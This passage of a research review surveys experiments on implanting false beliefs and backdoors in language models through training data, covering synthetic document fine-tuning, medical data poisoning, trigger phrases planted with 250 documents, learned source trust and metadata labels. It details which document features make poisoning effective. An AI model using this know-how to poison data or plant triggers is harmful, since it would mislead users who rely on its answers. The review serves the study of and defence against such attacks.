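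To test the third aspect, internal representation, Slocum and colleagues used probes trained on ordinary facts. These probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, again except for egregious claims. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with 20 true and 20 false implanted claims, picked out most of the false ones. It failed on every event dated after the end of the training data and on three of the five dated just before it.

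Egregious claims did worst on all three measures. The best predictor of success was how much probability the model had given the false answer before fine-tuning.

### How much false text it takes

The implanted claims typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, though egregious claims needed more. To find out which features of the documents mattered, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set that contained contradictions, vague statements and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with one another and stating the claim plainly helped a lot. Making them look realistic had much less effect, and citing credible people and institutions made little difference.

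With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, writing them from more varied prompts barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it much more likely to use the claim in other tasks. The documents in the most effective corpus agreed about the claim and varied in almost everything else, as a historian would expect of independent testimony.

These numbers don't apply directly to the web. Common Crawl contains about as many Pravda pages as Slocum and colleagues had fine-tuning documents, but the Pravda pages covered many stories and would have been mixed with competing accounts throughout pretraining. The fine-tuning documents dealt with one claim, made up half of the fine-tuning text and came at the end of training.

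*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) varied the share of false text instead. Models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters were pretrained further on passages about 52 well-known facts, written in styles such as news, forums and encyclopedias. The false passages stated, for example, that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, or that the square root of 49 is 8. When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. The share of unclear answers stayed about the same, so the false answers were replacing correct ones.

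When the training data was evenly split between true and false answers, the models gave false answers somewhat less than half the time. The simplest explanation is that they had learned the correct answers in their original pretraining, an advantage Krestnikov's models lacked. The models' answers often stayed stable for a long period, then switched rapidly to the false one.

There are two reasons to be careful with these percentages. The training text contained only the 52 facts, whereas a developer updating a model would include a lot of other material. Training also seems to have damaged the general abilities of some of the models. Early in training, these models could write a coherent justification for a false answer, but later their explanations broke down into fragments and repetition, and they did much worse on a test of common sense.

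A tiny share of false text in a large corpus can also affect a model. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes an experiment in which Alber, Yang and colleagues added false medical information to a popular training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they added 2,000 articles, which made up one million of the 100 billion training tokens, and the resulting models produced 4.8% more harmful content. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* reports that the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

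The false articles were about particular medical topics, so they must have made up much more than one token in 100,000 of the text on those topics.

Fine-tuning a model into a chatbot doesn't reliably remove such errors. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was planted to favour one side in each of 100 comparisons, half factual and half between products. After fine-tuning, these models still gave the planted answers more often than models trained without the planted text. One chatbot wrote that Texas is smaller than California and made up areas for both states. If the planted text was evenly divided, each comparison had about a million tokens, which is at the low end of the range that Slocum and colleagues found.

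### A false answer without a false decision

A model can learn to repeat a falsehood without using it much. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained control models on the same number of true statements. The models trained on false statements gave the wrong capital a higher probability than the right one in 95.8 to 100% of cases.

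The models then used their knowledge in a guessing game. The game has eight city cards, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. With the falsely trained models, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the controls, and the correct capital 3.3 to 26.4 points less often. Some of the extra mistakes were unrelated cities, because mixing answers based on Paris with answers based on Berlin can make a third card fit best.

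This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that implanted claims affect other tasks. The training text probably explains much of the difference. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from templates, while Slocum and colleagues used varied documents with a supporting story and found that variety matters for indirect uses of a claim but hardly at all for direct questions about it. The claim that Berlin is the capital of France is also blatantly false, which may contribute to the difference. The two studies used different models too, so only an experiment that trained copies of the same model on each kind of text would settle the question.

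Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said they had taken legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on text that included 100 passages of the false posts, less than 2% of the total, and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted arson arrests on a scale or of a kind that police had not reported. It did so in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected posts instead, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

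Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so checking the answers for that number would have missed more than half of the errors. To see what the model had learned, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58% of responses, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages with the wrong number but accurate wording never led to it.

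Models that relearned the correct answer didn't always make good decisions with it. In one set of runs with the capitals, models given further training on true statements chose the right answer in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but they were right only 10.8% of the time in the guessing game, which is worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never read the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones rather than replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The 10.8% result comes from only three runs, and the models' answers looked close to random, so it may reflect damage to their ability to answer the questions more than a lingering belief in the false capital.

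### Planted triggers are different from changed beliefs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents in the training data to make them produce gibberish after a particular phrase. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not. The number required stayed about the same even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

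The 250 documents planted a response to a trigger phrase in the model. It behaves normally until the phrase appears, and it hasn't learned anything false about the world. The result therefore doesn't show that so few documents can make a large model believe an arbitrary claim.

The number probably stays constant because clean documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them doesn't train the model to predict something else after it. A false claim about cakes, by contrast, competes with every accurate recipe in the corpus. In the experiments of Krestnikov and of Churina and colleagues, the balance between true and false text on the same question had a large effect, so adding accurate documents should help protect a belief. None of these experiments measured whether the number of documents needed to change a belief grows with the size of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues found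 that a gibberish response could survive fine-tuning when only 0.001% of the training text was planted, but they tested beliefs only at 0.1%.

Planted responses can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a trigger that made the model switch from English to German slowly became less effective. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the planted documents into the earlier training.

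### When agreement points to a common author

Training makes a model more likely to accept a claim when many documents agree on it, whatever the reason they agree. Documents can agree because they accurately describe the real world or because, like the synthetic documents about cakes, they describe the same invented one. Whether their agreement is evidence of truth depends on how likely they would have been to agree if different people had written them.

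Suppose that ten documents give the same exact figure, that there are 100 possible wrong figures, and that the chance of one author having written all ten was 1% before reading them. If independent writers on this subject are right 90% of the time, all ten would agree about 35% of the time. Because independent writers would agree this often, the chance of a single author rises only to about 3%. The ten documents multiply the odds that the figure is right, relative to any particular rival, by about 35,000, compared with 900 for one document.

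If independent writers are right only 30% of the time, ten of them would all agree about six times in a million. When ten documents do agree, the probability that they share a single author is therefore above 99.9%, and together they raise the odds that the figure is correct by a factor of 43, the same as one document would. This calculation assumes that a single author is as reliable as anyone else, though a forger would be less reliable. On subjects where honest sources usually disagree, such as casualty figures in the first hours of a battle, perfect agreement is mainly evidence of copying or a common author.

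Agreement is worth more when it is with evidence that the author could not control, such as the records of Galileo's blindness in the Vrain-Lucas case. The false law of gravity lacks such support because it conflicts with a large body of physics and astronomy that the fine-tuning documents did not replace. But a false report that Indonesia has withdrawn an application is related to very little that the model has already learned. Documents about the event would look much the same whether different journalists had reported it or one person had invented it, so to distinguish the two cases a model would need some information about where the documents came from.

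## Do models learn by themselves which sources to trust?

A model might learn which sources are reliable without being told. If encyclopedia articles usually help to predict other documents and anonymous forum posts usually don't, training could lead a model to absorb more from a new article than from a new post. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) demonstrated a small-scale version of this. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Here it is implicit because the loss treats every statement alike and never rewards the model for being selective.

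### An experiment with random tags

The researchers took 4,000 famous people from a database and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced each name with an alias, a random string of characters, so a question might read "When was xyz born?" Other training examples, which they call definitions, start with a tag and then link an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag is another random string, so the model can't know from pretraining what it means.

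In the first stage, they fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and on questions with answers. The definitions for 1,000 people carried one tag and gave the right name, while those for another 1,000 carried a different tag and gave the wrong name. If the answers describe xyz as a queen born in the first century BC, a definition with the unreliable tag might say that xyz is Socrates. No training example contained both a definition and a question, so the model could connect them only through its weights.

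Unsurprisingly, the model used definitions with the reliable tag, since they help to predict the training answers. It answered new questions about people with reliable-tagged definitions better than questions about people without a definition. Definitions with the unreliable tag made its answers slightly worse, so it had not learned to ignore them completely.

The second stage tested whether the model had learned which tag to trust. The researchers continued to fine-tune it on definitions of 800 new people, half with each tag. All of these definitions were correct, and the training data contained no questions about these people, so the tag was the only hint about which definitions to rely on. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag.

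The gap was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new random tags and aliases. It was considerably larger when the researchers simply asked the model for the name behind an alias. The training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition, so the model seems to have memorised them equally well but used those with the unreliable tag less.

An earlier version of the paper, *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (2023), includes a comparison in which each definition came directly before the question. The model then relied on new definitions with the reliable tag and ignored those with the unreliable one. The tags influenced what the model learned in training less strongly.

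### What strengthens the effect

The tags don't have to be perfectly accurate for the model to learn from them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the reliable tag came with a correct definition and the unreliable tag with a wrong one. At 50%, the tags carried no information, and the model treated them alike. As the tags became more accurate, the difference in how the model treated them grew. At 95%, the model made more use of wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag than of correct definitions with the usually unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the wrong definitions. Langlois and Seignobos warned historians against this habit of accepting everything from a good author. The habit would also make it easier to mislead a model by planting a false article on a copy of a respected news site.

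Larger models showed more of the effect. It appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, but on a harder set of questions about books and films, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. The effect is probably at least as strong in today's models, which are far larger, but these experiments can't confirm that.

The effect also depended on batch size, the number of examples used for each adjustment of the weights. It weakened as batches grew and practically vanished when each adjustment used the whole dataset, but the model also learned everything else less well.

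Word order also had a large effect. When the name came before the alias, the model could not produce the name from the alias in either stage, much as Lampinen and colleagues' model failed to name celebrities from their descriptions. When the tag came last, the effect disappeared for questions about the name and weakened for the other questions. This is probably because a language model processes text from left to right, so the tag can't influence its prediction of a name that comes earlier. If that is right, an outlet's name would influence what the model learns from an article more at the top than at the bottom.

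The effect was about the same size when all the data was mixed into one round of fine-tuning instead of two stages, which matters because developers don't normally sort a corpus so that lessons about sources come first. Pretraining isn't essential either, since a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak version of the effect, and so did an image-recognition network trained on grids of handwritten digits. In the number puzzles, the definitions stopped making any difference once more training questions about each alias had raised accuracy to about 99%, so a source's reputation seems to matter most when there is little direct evidence.

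### Choosing between two news sources

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested sources that directly contradict each other, whereas nothing contradicted the new definitions in the tag experiment. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unattributed description that matched one of the two. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on this data, then asked it about the other 20 chatbots.

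| How often TechNews matched the unattributed description | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, a model that trusted each source in proportion to its record would have followed TechNews about three-quarters of the time. The model followed it 92% of the time, which is closer to the best strategy of always choosing the more reliable source. But the model only had to repeat a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to behave in the way the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

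In both experiments, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data, whether or not its claims are true. If most of a corpus repeated a conspiracy theory, the sources that promoted it would help predict other documents, and a model could learn to absorb more from them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this danger themselves. Truth-discovery programs fail in a similar way when they score each source against a mistaken majority.

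### Why a tag could change what a model learns

One proposed mechanism is gradient alignment. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If the model takes a step of size η on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

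−η × (gradient of definition · gradient of question)

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. When the gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. When they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without any benefit to the answer.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with those of their questions. This is good evidence that the first stage changes how the model learns later. However, the finding comes close to restating the effect, because training on a definition could hardly improve the answer to a question if their gradients were not aligned. It is harder to explain why the alignment extends to people who were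 not in the first stage.

They suggest that training in small batches tends to settle on weights for which the gradients of different examples agree. Aligning the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions does little harm, while doing the same for wrong definitions would push the answers in the wrong direction. The batch-size result fits this explanation, since the tendency should weaken as batches grow. But large batches also made the models worse at everything, so the team doesn't treat the result as conclusive.

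The other possible mechanism is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions with the two tags slightly differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers a question. To test this, the researchers trained a probe to predict which tag an alias's definition had carried from the model's internal activity during a question about that alias. The probe succeeded when the definitions put the alias first, but it did no better than guessing with the usual order of tag, alias and name, even though the tags affected learning in that order too.

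Krasheninnikov concludes in a summary of the paper that selective retrieval is wrong, or at least incomplete as stated. However, the test doesn't rule out selective retrieval, because a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a complicated form. The model might also retrieve only from wherever it keeps reliable definitions and get noise for everything else, which wouldn't require it to recover the tag.

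A simpler interpretation is that the model learns to read the tags as "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this description helpful, but it doesn't explain why a tag's meaning should affect what the model does later when no tag is present. They also tried definitions that used the actual words "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better when asked for a name, but not when asked about details such as the person's country. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect as a kind of abduction, or inference to the best explanation, in which a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains why its claims match other text. That describes what the model seems to infer, but not how.

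Although the probe for tags failed, Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis at Cambridge, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), reports that models keep some record of when they learned a fact. After models were fine-tuned on several datasets in sequence, a probe could distinguish facts learned in early stages from those learned in late ones with about 90% accuracy.

All the experiments on tags used artificial data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say an important next step is to repeat them with the kind of text that real models train on.

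### When credible names made no difference

Slocum and colleagues tested more realistic documents and found little sign that apparent credibility matters. They took their finished collection of synthetic documents, which had successfully implanted false claims, and had a model rewrite it in four ways. The rewrites included one that replaced all the fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, one that used believable fictional ones, and one that removed every affiliation and sign of authority. These changes did not strongly affect how much the fine-tuned models believed the false claims.

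The fourth version replaced the technical language with everyday words. Belief fell somewhat on some of the tests, especially one that gives the model long, highly technical descriptions of the true and false claims. The model may have treated technical language as a sign of authority, or it may have done worse because the training text no longer resembled the test. Slocum and colleagues note that this rewrite changed the documents more than the others did and often made them more generic, so they can't tell which change was responsible.

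The result seems to contradict the experiment with tags, but in that experiment Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained the model on 2,000 definitions in which the tag showed whether the name matched other text. Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained nothing comparable about institutions, so any difference in how the model treated them would have had to come from what it had learned in pretraining.

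A pretrained model has some information about sources' reputations. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when a prompt contains conflicting claims, models favour sources with more credible reputations. However, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they respond more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. A document that mentions a famous university also may not come from that university, since forgers and careless writers often cite respected institutions. The mention may therefore have given the model little information about which documents to rely on. The tags, by contrast, marked the statement itself and always appeared in the same place.

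The amount of repetition could also have hidden an effect of source credibility. Suppose a model treated 100 agreeing documents as independent sources, each right only 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Together they would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, so more credible sources could hardly raise the model's confidence. Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents, and belief in the more plausible claims was already high at 10,000. Credibility might matter more when a model has read only a few documents about a subject.

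The two results are compatible. A model can learn to use a marker that has predicted other text, but not every sign of authority in a document will necessarily affect what the model believes. Most forged text probably resembles Slocum and colleagues' documents more than it resembles tagged definitions, so their result is the better guide to how ordinary training on forged text will affect a model.

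### Truthful and untruthful personas

A model might also sort authors into groups. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that authors who tend to be truthful share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, which together form a "truthful persona". A model that predicts text well would learn to recognise this persona from context and continue the text as that persona would. It could then group an accurate medical website with an accurate newspaper, even if the two never covered the same subject.

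One experiment tested Alpaca, an early chat model, on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A probe that examined the model's activity while it processed a question could predict, before the model wrote anything, whether the answer would be truthful. The probe did better than guessing, with a score that peaked at about 65% on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. But it may have been responding to features of the question, such as a false assumption in its wording.

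They also fine-tuned the model on true or false answers to some of the questions and tested it on other questions that shared no facts with the first set. As a control, they fine-tuned it on ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate set of misconceptions, human judges |
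|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

The model could not have learned the answers from the fine-tuning questions, so something more general must have changed. But part of the improvement on TruthfulQA may come from a shortcut, since many of its questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often correct. On the separate set, training on true answers raised the score by only five points, and each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Training on false answers lowered the score by much more, so these results are stronger evidence that a model can learn to be generally untruthful than that it can learn to be generally truthful.

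Joshi and colleagues wanted to find out what the training data has to contain, so they trained small models from scratch on equations written by simulated authors. Each equation used one of four invented operators, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction.

In one corpus, authors A and B nearly always used the true meanings of the four operators and author C nearly always used the false ones. In another, each of the three was right about only two operators, with little overlap. Both corpora also included authors who had used only three of the operators, and the researchers tested what the model predicted for the fourth. With the first corpus, which had consistent groups of truthful and untruthful authors, the model predicted true answers for authors who had been truthful so far and false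 answers for those who had not. With the second, there was no clear pattern. The model predicted false answers even for the most truthful of these authors, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

Further probes of the model trained on consistent groups suggest that it computed both answers before selecting one. For the fourth operator, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author the equation named. They recovered answers to an unrelated operation, used as a control, less than half the time. If large models work the same way, fine-tuning could make a chatbot more truthful by changing which answer it selects, without teaching it new facts.

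The arithmetic experiment doesn't show that a model can tell which group is truthful. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, and swapping the labels would leave every equation in the corpus unchanged. The same ambiguity prevents a statistical program from choosing between mirror-image sets of reliabilities. A network of forged news sites with a common style and a consistent story could form a persona just as well as honest newspapers do. Joshi and colleagues suggest that labels from fact-checking websites might help a model separate true statements from false ones. If so, a small amount of text could act as a trusted set for the rest.

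In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, every equation began with a token that named its author, so authors were easy to identify. In ordinary text, a model has to infer the author from the writing. The researchers cite earlier evidence that models can represent properties that a text doesn't state. But a model that identifies reliable sources by their style will also absorb claims from forgers who imitate that style.

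## Does labelling documents with their source help?

Developers can supply some of the information about sources that most corpora lack by putting a label, such as a web address, at the start of each training document. They usually don't train the model to predict the label itself. For a document x with label c, the loss becomes

loss(x | c) = −Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Training uses the ordinary pretraining loss, but the model is given the label before it predicts the first token. Researchers call this metadata conditioning. Metadata is information about a document, such as its web address, date or country.

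### What a label lets a model store

Suppose that the 70 recipes that give 450°F all come from one website and the 30 that give 350°F all come from another. If nothing else distinguishes the recipes, a model trained without labels can't get its average loss on the temperature below 0.61. Labels would let it reach zero, by predicting 450°F after the first site's address and 350°F after the second's. The model would then have stored each site's claim instead of a single mixture of the two, much as Langlois and Seignobos wanted historians to write "Thucydides states".

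The training loss rewards a model for tying a claim to its source only where sources disagree. If a forged news site is the only one that reports a certain police raid, the model could learn to predict the story only after that site's address, after any address, or with no address at all. All three give the same loss on the training documents, so training doesn't force the model to tie the story to its source. Labels are therefore least certain to keep a claim tied to its source when the claim is obscure and only a propagandist has written about it.

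Labels also don't determine what the model should answer when a user asks about baking temperatures without naming a site. Developers often leave the label off about a tenth of the training text so that the model can work without one. If that tenth has the same mixture of recipes as the rest, the loss on it is lowest when the model gives 450°F a probability of 70%. A model could therefore learn to predict which temperature each site recommends and still repeat the majority's mistake when there is no label.

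### Training a model to name its source

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model to predict labels so that it could cite the document behind each answer. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each one a code, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for a document about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of them and cite their codes.

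The model correctly answered 88.8% of the questions in the other half. When its answer was right, its first choice of document was also right 47.3% of the time. The surnames in the document codes gave it a hint, but with random eight-digit codes it still cited the right document 39.8% of the time.

The model cited documents by their codes well only when the code came after every sentence, which added about 80% to the training text, or when the model learned to recite the rest of the document before naming it. With a single code at the start or end and no recitation, it cited poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that it then linked the code to the document as a whole and not to the separate facts in it. The model also needed to see each document several times with the sentences in a different order.

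Each fact appeared in only one document, so the model never had to choose between sources. The test also rewards correct attribution even when the source is unreliable, so a model would get full marks for tracing a false claim to the right forged article.

An auditor can also try to trace an answer to its source from outside the model. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and built a program that ranks the articles by how likely each is to support a given answer. The program ranked a correct article in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary text search. This would help someone investigate a reported false answer, but it doesn't change what the model learned.

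### Labels and the speed of learning

Most research on labels tests whether they help a model learn more from the same amount of text. In an early example, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained small models on invented biographies and calculated how many bits of information about people the models had stored. One-eighth of the training tokens came from "useful" biographies, and each fact in them appeared 100 times during training. The rest came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training.

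Junk data cut the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of 2, and with 300 exposures to each fact it disappeared. They compare the token to adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge.

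However, the junk wasn't false and didn't contradict the useful biographies. The useful biographies differed from the junk in that their facts recurred often enough for a model to learn them. By that standard, a network of forged sites that repeats the same stories could also count as rich in knowledge.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (January 2025) tested source labels on real web text. Its method, MeCo, puts the site's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. Ordinary training averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The unlabelled final stage was necessary, because a model trained with labels throughout averaged only 50.3% when tested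 without them.

Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, at 56.7%. Nothing in the string "7dsjuj3a-olp0" indicates that a site is an encyclopedia, so the benefit seems to come from learning which documents belong together. Short topic labels generated by another model, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well (56.6%), which suggests that the documents don't have to be grouped by source. The MeCo paper offers two explanations. The model may learn to prioritise useful groups, or it may just organise the corpus better without learning which groups are useful. Only the first would help with unreliable sources, and the experiments don't show which is correct.

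Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi reported a larger saving in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025). They used full web addresses and a model of similar size. Training on 60 billion tokens with addresses matched training on 100 billion without them. But the gain depended on whether the test included worked examples. With five examples before each question, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8%, against 46.7% for ordinary training. With no examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. They also tried MeCo's schedule and found no gain, possibly because their data, model and testing software differed from MeCo's.

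Labels that gave a document's quality or topic produced no speed-up in that study. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025), found that those labels had been too coarse. The quality score had only three values, because the dataset's makers had already discarded every document that scored below 3 out of 5. With two-digit scores, training on 60 billion tokens again matched training on 100 billion without labels. Detailed topic labels saved 20 billion tokens. Combining web addresses with detailed quality scores gave no extra benefit by the end of training.

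These scores come from a program that predicts how highly a language model would rate a page's educational value. They don't measure whether the page is true, so a well-written forgery could get a high score.

Another test in *Beyond URLs* gives the strongest reason to doubt that models learn about sources this way. It put the same five meaningless tokens in front of every document, so the label contained no information. The model still averaged 47.1%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training and 47.7% for full addresses. Its attention to these tokens differed between good and bad documents, so it may have used them to store its own estimate of quality. Better scores after training with labels are not enough to show that a model has learned anything from the labels' content.

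Training loss can also be a misleading measure of how useful a label is. The last part of a web address often summarises the page, so a model can lower its loss by copying words from the address. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues think this explains why loss fell faster with addresses than with other labels that were nearly as useful.

### When labels make inference worse

If every text is labelled with its source, learning to infer the source from the text does less to improve a model's predictions. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with artificial grammars, sets of rules that generate strings of symbols. Their grammars had five levels, each using one of two sets of rules, which made 32 combinations. In some training runs, half the strings had labels identifying the set used at one, three or all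 five levels, and the other half had blanks in place of labels.

The team then gave the models the beginning of a string, with no label, and checked whether they could complete it grammatically.

| Levels labelled in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols given | 50 symbols given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 85.6% |
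| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 82.4% |

With prompts of five symbols, models trained on full labels never succeeded, and probes of their internal activity did no better than chance at identifying which rules had produced the string. With longer prompts these models caught up, and those trained with partial labels did slightly better than those trained with none. All the models had about the same average loss on unlabelled text, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the problem.

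This fits the finding in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that addresses helped only when the prompt included worked examples. It is also compatible with *Beyond URLs*, which used probes and found that a model trained with addresses held more information about a document's author and quality. Those probes were applied to up to 100 tokens of text, and by that length most of the gap between Higuchi and colleagues' models had closed too.

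Real text, such as a news article, is very different from strings of symbols and contains many more clues to its source. But people often ask chatbots short questions, which contain fewer clues. If the effect also occurs with real text, a model that relied on labels in training could be worse at recognising a dubious source from a sentence or two.

### Can a claim stay behind its label?

The recipe example assumed that a model would give each site's answer after that site's label. *MAPLE* tested something close to this with facts that vary by country. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, so a model has to know which country a question is about. The team trained models from scratch on news articles, with or without the web address, country and continent at the top. They asked each of 1,700 questions twice, naming a different country in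 the prompt each time, and counted how often the model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries.

With 3 billion parameters, the model trained without labels did this for 21.4% of the questions and the one trained with labels for 24.1%. With 1 billion, the figures were 6.0% and 7.8%. Labels in training helped a little, and perhaps more in larger models, but most of the switching came from naming the country in the prompt. All the competing answers were true somewhere, so the model didn't have to reject any of them.

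In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to believe any statement placed in a special tag. This is almost the opposite of protecting a model, but it would let researchers run safety tests without a new round of synthetic document fine-tuning for every false belief. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents that each assumed a false claim, such as that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared, and put the claim in a tag before the document. As in metadata conditioning, they computed the loss only on the document.

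The models learned to use the tag. On simple questions about claims that were not in the training data, they acted on the tagged claim without mentioning the tag 86% of the time after training on 10,000 claims, compared with 9% before training. But when Sutradhar and Roger trained models on the documents alone, false beliefs also appeared without the tag, at a rate of 56%. This rose to 67% and 77% at higher learning rates, which adjust the weights more at each step. Although every document began with the tag, the training loss does not penalize a model for holding the beliefs when the tag is absent.

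To stop belief in the documents' claims from rising when the tag was absent, Sutradhar and Roger added ordinary questions to the training data, with answers from the original model. Some questions had no tag, some had an empty tag and some had a tag about an unrelated subject. They made up most of the 5.6% of training examples that were not documents. At the lowest of three learning rates, belief without the tag stayed where it had been before training, but it rose at the two higher rates.

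Doing the same in pretraining would be hard. The original Qwen model had already learned a lot of accurate information, so its answers worked as a trusted set. A model in pretraining has no earlier version of itself to supply correct answers, and a developer who used another model's answers would need to know they were right. The tag also states the exact claim the document assumes, while a website's name covers thousands of claims, some of them true.

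The fine-tuned models seemed to believe a claim while the tag was present, rather than just remembering that a source made it and leaving open whether it was true. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". The original model produced many of these words when it read a false claim in the tag. The fine-tuned model produced about as few for false claims as for true ones.

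### Which experiments measured belief?

Only Sutradhar and Roger deliberately trained models on false claims with labels and then tested whether the models believed the claims. The other studies measured efficiency, storage, attribution or steering, which means changing a model's output by putting a chosen label in the prompt.

| Study | Did labelled sources contradict each other? | Were some claims known to be false? | What it measured |
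|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | No | No, the people were invented | Naming the right document |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | No | No, the people were invented | Amount of information stored |
| *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* | Not controlled | Not controlled | Efficiency and steering |
| *URLs Help, Topics Guide* and *Beyond URLs* | Not controlled | Not controlled | Efficiency; the earlier study also tested steering |
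| Higuchi and colleagues | No claims, only strings | No | Completing strings and inferring their rules |
| *MAPLE* | Yes, by country | No | Switching between true answers |
| Sutradhar and Roger | No, but claims contradicted earlier knowledge | Yes | Belief with and without the tag |

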